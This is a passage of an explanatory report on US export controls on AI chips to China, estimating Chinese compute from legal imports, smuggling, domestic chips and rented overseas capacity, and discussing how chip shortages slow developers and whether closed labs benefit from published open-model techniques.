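# Chip export controls and Chinese frontier AI, and what closed labs gain from open models

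## What do the two claims say, and what rules are in force?

Chip export controls require companies to get a government licence before supplying certain processors, or the machines that make them, to buyers in particular countries. Since October 2022 the United States has applied such controls to the chips that train and run AI, with China as the main target. Over the same period, Chinese companies including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) have released many of the strongest open-weight models, whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download. The leading American companies, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, keep the weights of their best models private and describe few of their methods.

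This situation has led to two claims about who will lead in AI. The chip claim is that the controls will slow the development of the most capable Chinese models. The uptake claim is that closed developers, which keep their leading models' weights and most of their methods private, benefit from adopting techniques published by open developers, many of them Chinese. The claims are connected because a shortage of chips gives a developer a reason to look for efficient methods, and once it publishes them, rivals with plenty of chips can use them too.

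### The claims in testable form

A testable version of the claim that the controls slow China is that Chinese models will trail the frontier (the most capable models available at a given date) by more, or for longer, than they would without the controls. This gap is usually measured as the capability lag, the time between a frontier model reaching some level of measured ability and a follower's model reaching it.

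The phrase "than they would without the controls" makes the claim hard to test, because nobody can observe a 2026 in which Nvidia, the American company that designs most AI chips, sold freely to China. An eight-month lag doesn't by itself show whether the controls had any effect, since Chinese developers might have trailed by eight months anyway, or by two. The evidence has to show whether the controls left Chinese developers with fewer chips than they would have bought, and whether having fewer chips made their models weaker or later. The claim fails if smuggled, rented or Chinese-made chips make up for the loss, if better methods do, or if something other than chips was holding the developers back. It could also hold for some years and then fail, if the controls pushed China into building a chip industry that eventually supplied more than Nvidia would have.

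Officials have mostly aimed to slow China's AI development rather than stop it. *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*, a summary by the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, describes the December 2024 controls as "aimed at delaying China's development of advanced AI". A strong Chinese model therefore does not refute the chip claim. The official purpose is also narrower than winning a race for the best chatbot. BIS, the Commerce Department agency that writes the rules, has described its 2022 and 2023 controls as limits on China's ability to buy or make chips "critical for military advantage".

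A wider lag is also different from slower absolute progress. Suppose the frontier stands at 100 on some scale of ability and has been gaining 12 points a year, while a follower stands at 94, six months behind. These invented figures show where the two stand a year later:

| What happens during the year | Frontier | Follower | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both gain 12 points | 112 | 106 | 6 months |
| The follower slows to 9 points | 112 | 103 | 9 months |
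| The frontier speeds up to 18 points, the follower still gains 12 | 118 | 106 | 8 months |
| The follower slows to 9 points, the frontier slows to 6 | 106 | 103 | 6 months |

The lag depends on the leader's pace as well as the follower's, so it can grow while the follower improves as fast as ever, or hold steady while the follower slows down. In the third row, a lag that seems to be caused by export controls could come from faster progress in the United States, to which published Chinese techniques might have contributed.

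In testable form, the uptake claim is that closed developers' models become better or cheaper because of techniques that open developers published. Uptake by closed developers is also called reverse diffusion. A published technique is a method that a paper, released code or released weights describe well enough for others to rebuild it. The claim is hard to check because it requires that a closed developer used the technique and did not already have it or something as good. If OpenAI privately had a method a year before DeepSeek published it, OpenAI gained little from the publication, even if both companies' models now contain it. A technique can also make a model cheaper without making it better. For example, a method that halves the memory each conversation uses cuts the cost of serving users but may not make the model more capable.

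### What the chips do

An AI chip does a huge number of simple multiplications and additions at once. Compute is the computing power used to train, test and run models, and analysts measure it in operations or in numbers of a standard chip. Because stocks of chips mix several generations, analysts often convert them into H100-equivalents or B300-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s (a 2022 chip) or newer B300s that would have the same processing power.

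In pretraining, the first stage of training, a developer runs trillions of words through a model and adjusts its parameters after every batch. For a large model, this takes thousands of chips and weeks or months. The chips work on pieces of one calculation and constantly exchange results, so slow connections between them can leave fast processors idle. Post-training then refines the model for conversation, coding and other tasks. The newest controls may affect the two stages differently. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA, the US-funded broadcaster, that limits on rented chips would have a major impact on the big pretraining runs behind flagship releases. He expected American efforts against distillation, which is training one model on the outputs of a more capable one, to affect post-training sooner.

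Experiments also take chips. Before a large training run, researchers test ideas on smaller models, and many of the ideas fail. A developer with fewer chips can test fewer ideas. The ideas that work raise algorithmic efficiency, which is how much ability a developer gets from a given amount of compute. Physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency gives effective compute. A developer with a quarter of a rival's chips and methods four times as efficient has the same effective compute as the rival, at least until the rival adopts the methods.

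Serving a model, or answering users' requests, depends heavily on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) because the chips have to fetch the model's parameters from memory to produce each word. HBM is fast stacked memory that sits beside the processor, and China struggles to make it in volume. Weaker processors are less of a handicap in serving than in pretraining. According to an AFP report in The Straits Times, *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs*, some Chinese companies had already begun to run models on chips from Huawei and other domestic makers, though until recently developers largely preferred Nvidia's for training. Serving also competes with other uses for chips, because those answering users can't be used to develop the next model at the same time.

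### Open weights, published methods and open source

People use "open" for several degrees of disclosure. Open weights let anyone run a model, modify it and inspect its architecture (the layout of its calculations), but the training data and training code may stay private. A developer can also publish a method in a paper without releasing any weights. Open source is a stricter standard. In October 2024 the Open Source Initiative, a standards body for software licences, adopted a definition that calls for the code and enough detail about the data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Few leading open-weight models meet it.

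An open developer here means a company that releases its models' weights and usually describes its methods. For the uptake claim, the methods matter more than the weights, because a closed developer has little use for the weights of a model weaker than its own. It may well want the method, though, and its engineers can use the released weights to check that the method works.

### The controls from 2022 to early 2026

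On 7 October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security issued the first of the present controls. According to its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), the rule covered advanced computing chips, computers that contain them, and items for supercomputers and chipmaking. It applied to a chip only if the chip both calculated quickly and exchanged data quickly with other chips. Nvidia responded with the H800, a version of the H100 that calculated about as quickly but had much slower links to other chips, and sold it legally in China.

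The bureau closed that route on 17 October 2023. It dropped interconnect speed as a test and added performance density, a chip's processing power relative to its area, as Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* explains. The same package extended licensing to 43 countries to catch shipments through third parties. It also covered Chinese companies outside China. In May 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* restated that a firm with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China has needed a licence since 17 November 2023, wherever it is located. Nvidia then designed the H20, which had roughly 15% of the H100's processing power but faster memory, so it was weak for pretraining but useful for serving models. The Trump administration imposed a licence requirement on the H20 in April 2025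 and agreed that summer to let sales resume.

At the end of the Biden administration, the December 2024 rules put controls on HBM, and in January 2025 the bureau published the AI Diffusion Rule. That rule would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide, sorted countries into tiers with allocations for some of them, and controlled the weights of advanced models. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, but that month the bureau announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it in the meantime. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* notes that the older controls on China stayed in place.

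In December 2025 President Trump announced that he would allow sales of the H200, an H100 with more and faster memory, to approved customers in China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), published on 15 January 2026, carried this out by replacing a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for the H200, its equivalents and weaker chips, subject to conditions. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, judged in *A Changing Export Control Landscape* that the sales would help Chinese firms offset their shortage of compute in the short term but did not appear to be changing China's push for its own chips.

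The chip claim is harder to test because the controls have changed over the years, and a model may have been trained on chips that its developer bought legally under an earlier rule.

### The rule on overseas data centres

Until November 2026, Chinese companies that could not buy advanced Nvidia chips could usually rent them through remote access, which means using chips in a data centre abroad over the network without importing them. The US Bureau of Industry and Security had concluded in 2009 that providing computing capacity fell outside its regulations, and reaffirmed this in 2014, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Data centres in South-east Asia grew because of this business. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became regular top-ten importers of AI chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys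 a New Toaster* (2026).

The new rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November 2026. Its stated aim is to undermine the ability of companies from China and other countries of concern to train advanced models on American chips. It is an interim final rule, so it already binds companies while the bureau takes comments until 19 January 2027. Under a recent executive order, it uses "Super Intelligence" where earlier rules used "AI".

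Its central provision requires a licence for supplying advanced chips when the supplier knows that a data centre will use them to give a large amount of compute to a company from China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12,000,000 units of aggregate "total processing performance" (TPP). A chip's TPP is the number of operations it performs each second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is roughly 15,800 and the threshold equals about 760 H100s. This is close to the Reuters figure of roughly 750 in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*.

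This limit is low for a frontier developer. DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s. The limit applies to a single data centre or to several "linked" ones, meaning sites that share resources and balance workloads as a unit. A large pretraining run needs closely connected chips, so a developer would struggle to stay under the limit by splitting the run across separate sites. Serving users is easier to split up, provided the sites do not share the load.

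The owner or operator of a data centre must also obtain a licence if, after the chips were originally exported, the data centre starts providing compute above the threshold to a Chinese customer. Access through an intermediary also counts, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose social media posts or products in online shops, are exempt.

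Shipments of advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil now generally need a licence, even when no Chinese company is involved, because the bureau sees a higher-than-normal risk of diversion there. Companies with American headquarters or an American parent are exempt if suppliers file monthly reports, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026). According to The Business Times, the Financial Times reported on 26 November that Nvidia had told its manufacturing partners to stop sending servers to the four South-east Asian countries. The rule also narrows the ways certain foreign chip designers, including Chinese ones, can have advanced chips made abroad, and formally repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule.

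The legal basis for limiting rented compute is less firm than the provisions suggest. The bureau now maintains that its 2023 controls already barred rentals to Chinese companies, but Morrison Foerster considers that claim contestable. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the bureau had campaigned for a bill in Congress to cover remote access, apparently because it believed it lacked the power to do so itself. If a court agreed that it lacked this power, the limits on rented compute would be more vulnerable to legal challenge than the licensing of shipments.

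Operators already providing compute above the threshold have 90 days from 19 November to obtain a licence. VOA reported that the bureau said in guidance on 1 December that some of these operators must have permission by 17 February 2027 to continue. The bureau will decide applications case by case, with no stated presumption of approval or denial, so how much rented compute Chinese developers lose depends largely on those decisions.

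## How much computing power do the controls deny Chinese developers?

The controls deny Chinese developers the difference between the compute they have and the compute they would have if Nvidia could sell to them freely. Analysts can roughly estimate how much compute the developers have. To estimate how much they would otherwise have, analysts must guess how much the developers would have spent, how many chips Nvidia could have supplied and how many Beijing would have let in.

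Chinese developers get compute through legal imports, smuggling, remote access to data centres abroad, and chips made by Chinese companies. The broadest public count is *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, which Aqib Zakaria wrote in April 2026 for ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology. He gives most of his ranges a 90% chance of containing the true figure.

| Channel | Best estimate (H100-equivalents) | Range | How Zakaria made it |
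|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 | Company filings and sales data |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1,345,000 | Simulation from press reports and indictments |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 | Company reports and shipment data |
| Remote access | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 | Simulation from known and suspected clusters |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million | Sum of the four |

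Nick Corvino, also of ChinaTalk, instead estimated how much compute China's AI companies would need for the training and serving they do, and he also arrived at 2.8 million. He and Zakaria worked independently, but Corvino's method involved more guesswork, so the match may be partly luck. Zakaria trusts the total only to within an order of magnitude.

### Legal imports and Chinese-made chips

Legal imports are the easiest to count because Nvidia and its main American competitor, AMD, are public companies that report their sales. Chinese buyers acquired about 198,000 of Nvidia's A100s before October 2022. Over the following year they bought about 116,000 H800s and 121,000 A800s (the A100's version for China). They then bought about 1.5 million H20s before the licence requirement of April 2025. Those H20s add only 224,000 H100-equivalents to the total because their processors are much weaker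 than the H100's.

Most legal imports in 2026 were weaker cards. Chinese companies bought more than a million Nvidia gaming and workstation cards that year, according to Financial Times reporting relayed in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*. These cards are mostly useful for simpler jobs such as prefill, the step in which a model processes the prompt before answering.

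Huawei made about 700,000 of the 904,000 H100-equivalents in the domestic row. Both figures are based on the manufacturers' specifications, and ChinaTalk notes that nobody has shown publicly how well Huawei's chips meet theirs.

### Smuggled chips

The most detailed estimate of smuggling is *Diversion and resale* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI. It estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through the end of 2025, with 90% confidence and a median of 660,000. Epoch AI combined two estimates, one based on evidence of chips leaving the legal supply chain (diversion) and the other on evidence of chips reaching buyers in China (resale). Every smuggled chip goes through both steps, so the two estimates should be about the same.

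The diversion estimate starts from indictments and press investigations, which allege that about 282,000 H100-equivalents were diverted or went missing in 2024 and 2025. Two cases account for almost nine-tenths of that total. US prosecutors accuse employees of Supermicro, an American server maker, of diverting chips that Epoch AI counts as about 141,000 H100-equivalents. Bloomberg's reporting suggests that about 111,000 more are missing from the Malaysian data centres of Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company.

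Epoch AI adjusted the alleged total down because some allegations may be false and some diverted chips may never have reached China. It then adjusted the total up for undetected smuggling, and this second adjustment matters more. Epoch AI's central guess is that investigators and reporters found about a quarter of the diversion, a figure based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. The median estimate is 530,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

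The resale estimate multiplies the number of sellers in China's grey market by the number of chips each one sells. Epoch AI used journalists' interviews and sales contracts to assume that there were between 38 and 150 sellers in 2024, most selling between 200 and 12,000 chips a year. It then scaled the total up because it thinks about 18% of smuggled chips bypass these sellers. This gives a median estimate of 700,000 chips, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

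To combine the two estimates, Epoch AI repeatedly drew random values for every uncertain input and averaged the two results, giving more weight to the diversion estimate. Averaging narrows the range because a very high draw from one estimate is usually paired with an ordinary draw from the other. This narrowing is justified only if the errors in the two estimates are independent. However, several cases appear in both, and Epoch AI can't tell how many of the chips that reporters saw on sale in China were the ones in the Supermicro indictment. The true range is therefore probably wider than 290,000 to 1.6 million.

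Epoch AI describes its median estimate of smuggled chips, 660,000 H100-equivalents, as roughly a third of China's total compute. The share is that high only if the total excludes rented chips. Epoch puts legal imports and domestic production together at about 1.2 million H100-equivalents, and adding the smuggled chips brings the total to about 1.86 million. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, puts smuggled chips at about a fifth of China's supply, according to an article in the Hindustan Times.

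Zakaria's figure of 452,000 is lower than Epoch AI's for two reasons of about equal weight. Zakaria counted fewer chips (378,000 against 466,000) and assumed that fewer of the 2025 chips were from Nvidia's newer and faster Blackwell generation. Each total is still well within the other's range, but this agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because both built on a 2024 estimate by Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security. A single case can also change the result substantially. The Supermicro news alone raised Zakaria's median for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000.

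### Rented compute abroad

Published estimates of remote access range from about a fifth of China's supply of computing power to more than a third. The Institute for Progress puts it at nearly a quarter, according to the Hindustan Times. Sigrid Wang of Hutong Research, a Chinese advisory firm, estimates roughly 30% in The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang is back, but China’s AI chip crunch is far from over*. Zakaria's April figures imply 37%. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, published after the November rule, lowers that to about a fifth.

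Analysts disagree about the share of China's computing power that is rented mostly because they disagree about how many chips China owns. Their estimates of the rented chips are close: Zakaria's figure is 1.03 million H100-equivalents, the Institute for Progress projected about one million for the end of 2026, and ChinaTalk's November model has roughly 1.2 million. But one million is nearly a quarter of a total of a little over four million, while 1.2 million is a fifth of a total of about six million.

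The rented share also depends on which chips are counted. When ChinaTalk included only compute that could train the most advanced models, the share rose from a fifth to a third, because rented chips sit in much larger clusters than Chinese-made ones. The higher share is more relevant for flagship models.

The April estimate may have been too high for its date. ChinaTalk reported in November, using Epoch AI's tracking, that sites in Malaysia and Indonesia with likely Chinese tenants added about 700,000 H100-equivalents between January and October 2026. If Chinese companies had already been renting a million in the spring, the total should by now be well above 1.2 million.

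These estimates also rely on much the same evidence, the few large sites that outsiders can see. Roughly 94% of the overseas compute that Epoch AI tracks at sites linked to Chinese tenants is in three data centres in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore. Smaller rentals from ordinary cloud companies are almost invisible. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, 2026) sets limits on the possible total. The lower limit is about 670,000 H100-equivalents, the amount that press reports and company statements account for. The upper limit is about nine million, the amount on the commercial rental market worldwide, excluding chips used by American frontier developers. King thinks the true figure is near the lower limit, but no cloud company publishes it. Zakaria asked the four largest American providers what share of their compute serves Chinese firms, and none told him.

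In April Zakaria doubted that Chinese companies could use rented chips for large training runs, because of the delay in sending data between China and the data centres. That objection seems weak, because the chips in a training run mostly exchange data with each other inside one site, and their distance from the engineers makes little difference. ChinaTalk's November article takes the opposite view to Zakaria, citing an analysis by Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI. The analysis suggests that six leading models from four Chinese developers show signs of Blackwell chips, which those developers could only have rented or smuggled.

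### What the November rule could remove

ChinaTalk estimates that the rule that took effect on 19 November covers nearly all of the visible rented compute that Chinese developers could use for frontier work. The actual loss depends on how many licences the Bureau of Industry and Security grants and how many chips Chinese companies keep renting in breach of the rule. A generous reading of the exemption for recommender systems could also leave much of the capacity at the two largest Johor sites in use. DayOne, which runs both sites, gets 69% of its revenue from one short-video company, which ChinaTalk takes to be ByteDance, the owner of TikTok.

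ChinaTalk modelled how much the rule would delay Chinese firms in reaching a given amount of compute in clusters of more than 2,000 chips. Each additional 10% of rented compute that the rule stops adds a little over a month of delay by the end of 2028. At that rate, stopping half of rented compute would delay Chinese firms by between five and six months. The delay in models would probably be shorter than the delay in compute.

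The rule may matter more for future growth than for chips already in use. Before it came out, the Institute for Progress had projected that rented compute would rise from one million to 2.8 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027, according to The Straits Times. In the extreme case, the rule could remove all 2.8 million by then, though some of the expansion was already in doubt. Oracle cancelled a lease of 100,000 chips to Tencent in early November. The Bureau of Industry and Security had also sent back applications from ByteDance and Alibaba for 1.12 million H200s in South-east Asia without acting on them. The Financial Times reported that Nvidia has told its cloud partners to provide at least 51% of their services to non-Chinese firms, though Nvidia hasn't confirmed this.

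### Why the approved H200s stayed out of China

Allowing H200 sales to China could have added more compute than any other change in 2026. The Institute for Progress estimated that the January rule could permit exports of up to a million chips, with about four times the computing power of the chips China could make for itself that year. But according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026), shipments to China couldn't exceed half of what American customers received, and the chips had to pass through the United States for independent testing and a 25% tariff.

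But Beijing was the larger obstacle. Soon after Washington cleared the H200, Chinese customs officers received orders to block it, according to the newsletter AI Central. The two governments' conditions also contradicted each other. The American licences required the chips to stay in China, while Beijing told companies to buy Nvidia chips only for their operations abroad. In April, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed that Nvidia had earned nothing from H200 sales to China.

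Beijing later relented a little. In July, The Information reported that Chinese officials would let companies buy limited numbers of H200s for training, perhaps fewer than 200,000 in total, and wanted them to run their models on Chinese processors. By November, several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each, while about 600,000 more were held in Hong Kong pending approval, according to CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, a Reuters report. Reuters attributed the delay to Beijing's reluctance to rely more on American technology.

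The figure of 600,000 comes from two unnamed people, and Nvidia's accounts only partly support it. CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips to China* reported that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's generation to China in its third quarter. Several smuggling cases in Epoch AI's study imply a price of about $25,000 for an H100. At that price, $2.4 billion would buy fewer than 100,000 chips, so most of the stockpile would have to come from earlier or later sales. Nvidia announced on 17 November that it had stopped these shipments but gave no reason.

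If the figure is right, the chips in Hong Kong equal about 600,000 H100s in processing power. That is more than all the legal imports in Zakaria's count and close to Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggling. Prices suggest that Chinese companies wanted the chips despite Beijing's refusal. By the end of October, sellers in mainland China were asking more than six million yuan (about $900,000) for a server with eight H200s, roughly three times the price a year earlier.

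### Converting between units

The failure of the H200 sales also undermined forecasts. Grunewald had forecast that China would acquire 320,000 B300-equivalents in 2026, with a 90% range of 150,000 to 600,000, not counting rented compute. He expected about 60% to come from legally imported H200s, about 25% from Huawei's chips, and the rest from smuggling and from chips made abroad for Huawei through proxies.

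Comparing this with Epoch AI's smuggling estimate requires a common unit. Zakaria, citing Epoch AI, rates Nvidia's B200 at about 2.5 H100s, and the B300 is about as fast as the B200 when both calculate with 8-bit numbers. If Grunewald weighted chips the same way, the conversion is:

- His forecast for 2026: 320,000 × 2.5 = 800,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 375,000 to 1.5 million.
- The H200s within it: 60% of 800,000 = 480,000 H100-equivalents.
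- Everything else: 320,000 H100-equivalents.

Grunewald's forecast for one year was larger than Epoch AI's median of 660,000 for all smuggling through 2025. Most of the H200s never arrived, and the remaining 320,000 is below his range. China could still have ended up inside the range if its own chipmakers did better than he expected. They appear to have done so, since Tom's Hardware reports that Huawei will make 1.6 million chips this year.

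The conversion leaves out memory and networking, which both matter in practice. An H20 counts as about a seventh of an H100, even though Zakaria considers the H20 arguably the better chip for serving models. An H200 counts the same as an H100 despite its better memory, and an H800 counts as a full H100 despite its slow links.

The answer also depends on the number format, which is how many bits a chip uses for each number. A B300 runs about three times as fast with 4-bit numbers as with 8-bit ones, while an H100 or H200 can't calculate in 4 bits. So one B300 is worth about 2.5 H100s for 8-bit work and up to 7.5 for work that tolerates 4-bit precision. Most of the chips in Grunewald's forecast were H200s and Huawei chips, which gain nothing from the 4-bit format.

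### The American lead in compute

*Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (Institute for Progress, 2025) compares the computing power that the United States and China would gain from chips made in 2026. It estimates that the United States would gain 21 to 49 times as much as China with no chip sales to China and no smuggling, but only 1.2 to 6.7 times as much with unlimited H200 sales. The ranges are wide partly because the higher figures assume that American companies make full use of a 4-bit number format. The second range also covers scenarios in which China buys different numbers of chips.

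Neither case matched 2026, when few H200s entered China but smuggling and renting continued. Other analysts, using different comparisons, have found American leads between these extremes. King put the compute that China owns at less than 5% of the American total, a lead of more than 20 times. *China's AI runs on American chips*, published by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, puts the lead at roughly 16 times.

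The smallest current estimate of the US lead in compute counts the chips that Chinese firms rent. *Recursive Self-Denial* (December 2026), by Rhodium Group, a research firm that specialises in China, compares the compute installed in the United States with all the compute available to Chinese firms. Rhodium expects a lead of 6 times in 2027, rising to 12 times if Washington enforces the rules on remote access and smuggling and withdraws the H200 licences.

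| Source | American lead | What it compares |
|---|---|---|
| Institute for Progress | 21 to 49 times | Computing power made in 2026, with no sales to China and no smuggling |
| Institute for Progress | 1.2 to 6.7 times | The same, with unlimited H200 sales |
| King | More than 20 times | Compute each country owns in 2026 |
| 80,000 Hours | About 16 times | AI computing power overall |
| Rhodium Group | 6 times, or 12 with strict enforcement | Compute in the US against all compute available to Chinese firms in 2027 |

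Rhodium's figures suggest how much Chinese firms depend on the channels Washington wants to close. If total American compute stayed the same, an American lead that doubled from 6 to 12 times would mean Chinese firms had lost half their compute. But some of the change could come from growth in American compute. Jefferies, an investment bank, forecast that the November rule might cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion next year. Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, replied that demand from other customers was strong enough to keep total revenue unchanged, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). If she is right, many of the chips Chinese companies lose may go to American companies.

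### What the controls have cost China

China would probably trail the United States even without the controls, so the American lead doesn't measure how much computing power they deny Chinese developers. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, according to 80,000 Hours, so they would have had less to spend on chips anyway. But they would probably have spent most of it on Nvidia's. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* notes that Nvidia had about 90% of China's market for AI compute before the controls.

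A cautious estimate compares the computing power Chinese companies bought with what the same money would have bought in H100s. Epoch AI calculates that they spent almost $18 billion on H20s and got about 220,000 H100-equivalents. At $25,000 each, $18 billion would have bought about 720,000 H100s. By this estimate, having to buy the weaker chip left them with about 500,000 fewer H100-equivalents in little more than a year. The loss was smaller for serving models because the H20 has fast memory. Nvidia also might not have had that many H100s to sell.

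The Institute for Progress scenarios imply a much larger loss. The think tank put American production for 2026 at 6.89 million B300-equivalents, a figure the Hudson Institute cites. If the American lead were 21-fold, China would get about 330,000. If it were fourfold, the mildest result for unlimited H200 sales in 8-bit terms, China would get about 1.7 million. The difference is roughly 1.4 million B300-equivalents, or 3.5 million H100-equivalents. Smuggled and rented chips offset some of that loss. The scenario also assumes that Beijing would let Chinese companies buy every H200 they wanted, which it did not do in 2026.

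The controls have plausibly denied Chinese developers between half a million and a few million H100-equivalents. They now have perhaps four to six million, so without the controls they might have had from a tenth more to nearly twice as much computing power. These figures exclude the chips that Chinese factories couldn't make because of the controls on chipmaking tools and high-bandwidth memory, which would raise the total. It is much more certain that the controls reduced China's supply than how much they reduced it. The largest unknown is how many American chips Beijing would have let its companies buy.

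## How does a shortage of chips slow a developer, and by how much?

A developer with too few chips has to cut back on pretraining, later training, experiments or service to users. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Export controls explain only part of that gap, but a chip shortage slows a developer in the same way whatever its cause.

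### Pretraining and reinforcement learning

The compute in a pretraining run is the number of chips multiplied by how fast each one works and how long the run lasts. A developer with half as many chips can train for twice as long or settle for half the compute. Training longer only helps up to a point, because it keeps the chips from other work while rivals release better models.

Pretraining used to take most of the leading developers' compute, but post-training has overtaken it. The main reason is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes the better kinds of attempt more likely. In mid-2025, SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, still described spending on reinforcement learning as small next to pretraining. According to a SemiAnalysis estimate cited in ChinaTalk by Zilan Qian,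 a researcher at GovAI, OpenAI and Anthropic together put about 5% of their compute into post-training and 67% into pretraining in early 2024. SemiAnalysis projected that by late 2026 post-training would take 55% and pretraining 7%.

Pretraining compute can grow even as its share of total compute shrinks. The leading developers' compute triples every year, according to Dwarkesh Podcast's *Why compute might get 10x more expensive in coming years*. At that rate, their total grew about 20-fold between early 2024 and late 2026, so pretraining compute roughly doubled while post-training compute grew more than 200-fold. Training compute can still fall from one model to the next. OpenAI probably used less for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5 because it concentrated on post-training a smaller model, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025).

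The shift towards reinforcement learning matters for any rule aimed at large clusters, such as the November 2026 rule on remote access, whose threshold is about 760 H100s in one data centre or a linked group. The rule covers large pretraining runs well, but reinforcement learning is easier to split across sites. It consists of two jobs, generating attempts and updating the model, and most of the chips may go to generating. In one test in *RL Systems Mind the Gap* (Chen, Cheang and Patel, 2026), 192 chips generated attempts and 64 updated the model. The 64 still spent 30% of their time waiting. The system also discarded 60% of the attempts it started, mostly because a few very long ones would have held up the rest.

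The generating chips in that test worked in 24 separate groups of eight. They don't need to be constantly synchronized with the updating chips, because training still works when attempts come from a slightly outdated version of the model. A developer could therefore spread the generating over several sites, each below the threshold, and keep a smaller cluster for updating. This means a limit on each site restricts pretraining more than reinforcement learning, although the Bureau of Industry and Security might treat such sites as linked, and a flagship model would need far more than the 256 chips in this test.

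Generating attempts is also the same kind of work as serving users, which the H20 does well. The H20s that Chinese companies bought legally therefore become more useful for training as developers do more reinforcement learning. A shortage of all kinds of chips would still hurt, because a developer that can generate fewer attempts gives its model less to learn from.

### Experiments, users and revenue

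Final training runs use a small share of a developer's research compute. Epoch AI estimates that they made up about 12% of MiniMax's R&D compute spending in 2025, excluding its Hailuo video models, and that OpenAI's share was similar. Most of the rest goes to experiments. A developer that protects its final training run from a shortage therefore has to cut experiments, so it finds fewer improvements for its next flagship model.

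Small experiments can't fully replace large ones, because some methods, such as the Transformer (the design behind nearly all current language models), bring bigger gains as training runs grow. A developer may therefore have to test an idea at considerable scale to find out whether it is worth using. The shortage also affects hiring. Qian says Chinese developers struggle to attract researchers from the United States partly because of the lack of freedom to try new ideas and the much lower pay.

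Serving users also takes a large share of a developer's chips. About 25% of Anthropic's compute serves paying customers, according to Financial Times reporting cited in Dagens PS's *AI-jätten satsar 9 100 miljarder*. OpenAI's share was also about a quarter in 2024, and a guess on the Dwarkesh Podcast puts it nearer half now. Suppose a developer uses 40 of its 100 units of compute for serving and 60 for research. If it loses 30% of its chips and keeps serving everyone, its research compute halves, from 60 units to 30. It could protect research by slowing its service or turning customers away, but then it would lose revenue.

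Revenue from serving users pays for more chips. In *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world’s compute by 2028*, SemiAnalysis founder Dylan Patel (2026) estimates that compute costs $10 million to $15 million per megawatt and that Anthropic earns up to $50 million per megawatt. At $50 million, each megawatt that serves users earns enough to pay for three to five megawatts, before other costs. Patel expects OpenAI and Anthropic to outbid other buyers because they earn more from the same compute. A developer with a weaker model earns less per chip, so an early shortage can widen the gap in chips.

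American developers also run short of compute. Anthropic had outages in early 2026 as demand rose, and OpenAI told investors that compute had become a limit on its product, according to Bloomberg reporting relayed by Inc. Russia. But American developers can usually buy more, while a Chinese company needs a licence as well as the money. Anthropic, for example, has agreed to pay SpaceX about $3.1 billion a month to use its Nvidia chips, according to Hindustan Times' *Don’t expect supersize profits from Anthropic any time soon* (2026).

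Having fewer users also gives a developer less data on how people use its model. *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), from the newsletter Interconnects, argues that reinforcement learning has made this data more valuable, because a developer can train directly on feedback from people using its coding tools at work. It describes this as the first clear technical area in which closed developers can dominate open ones. It also predicts that a developer's trouble raising money will affect its models three to nine months later.

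### A formula for the lag

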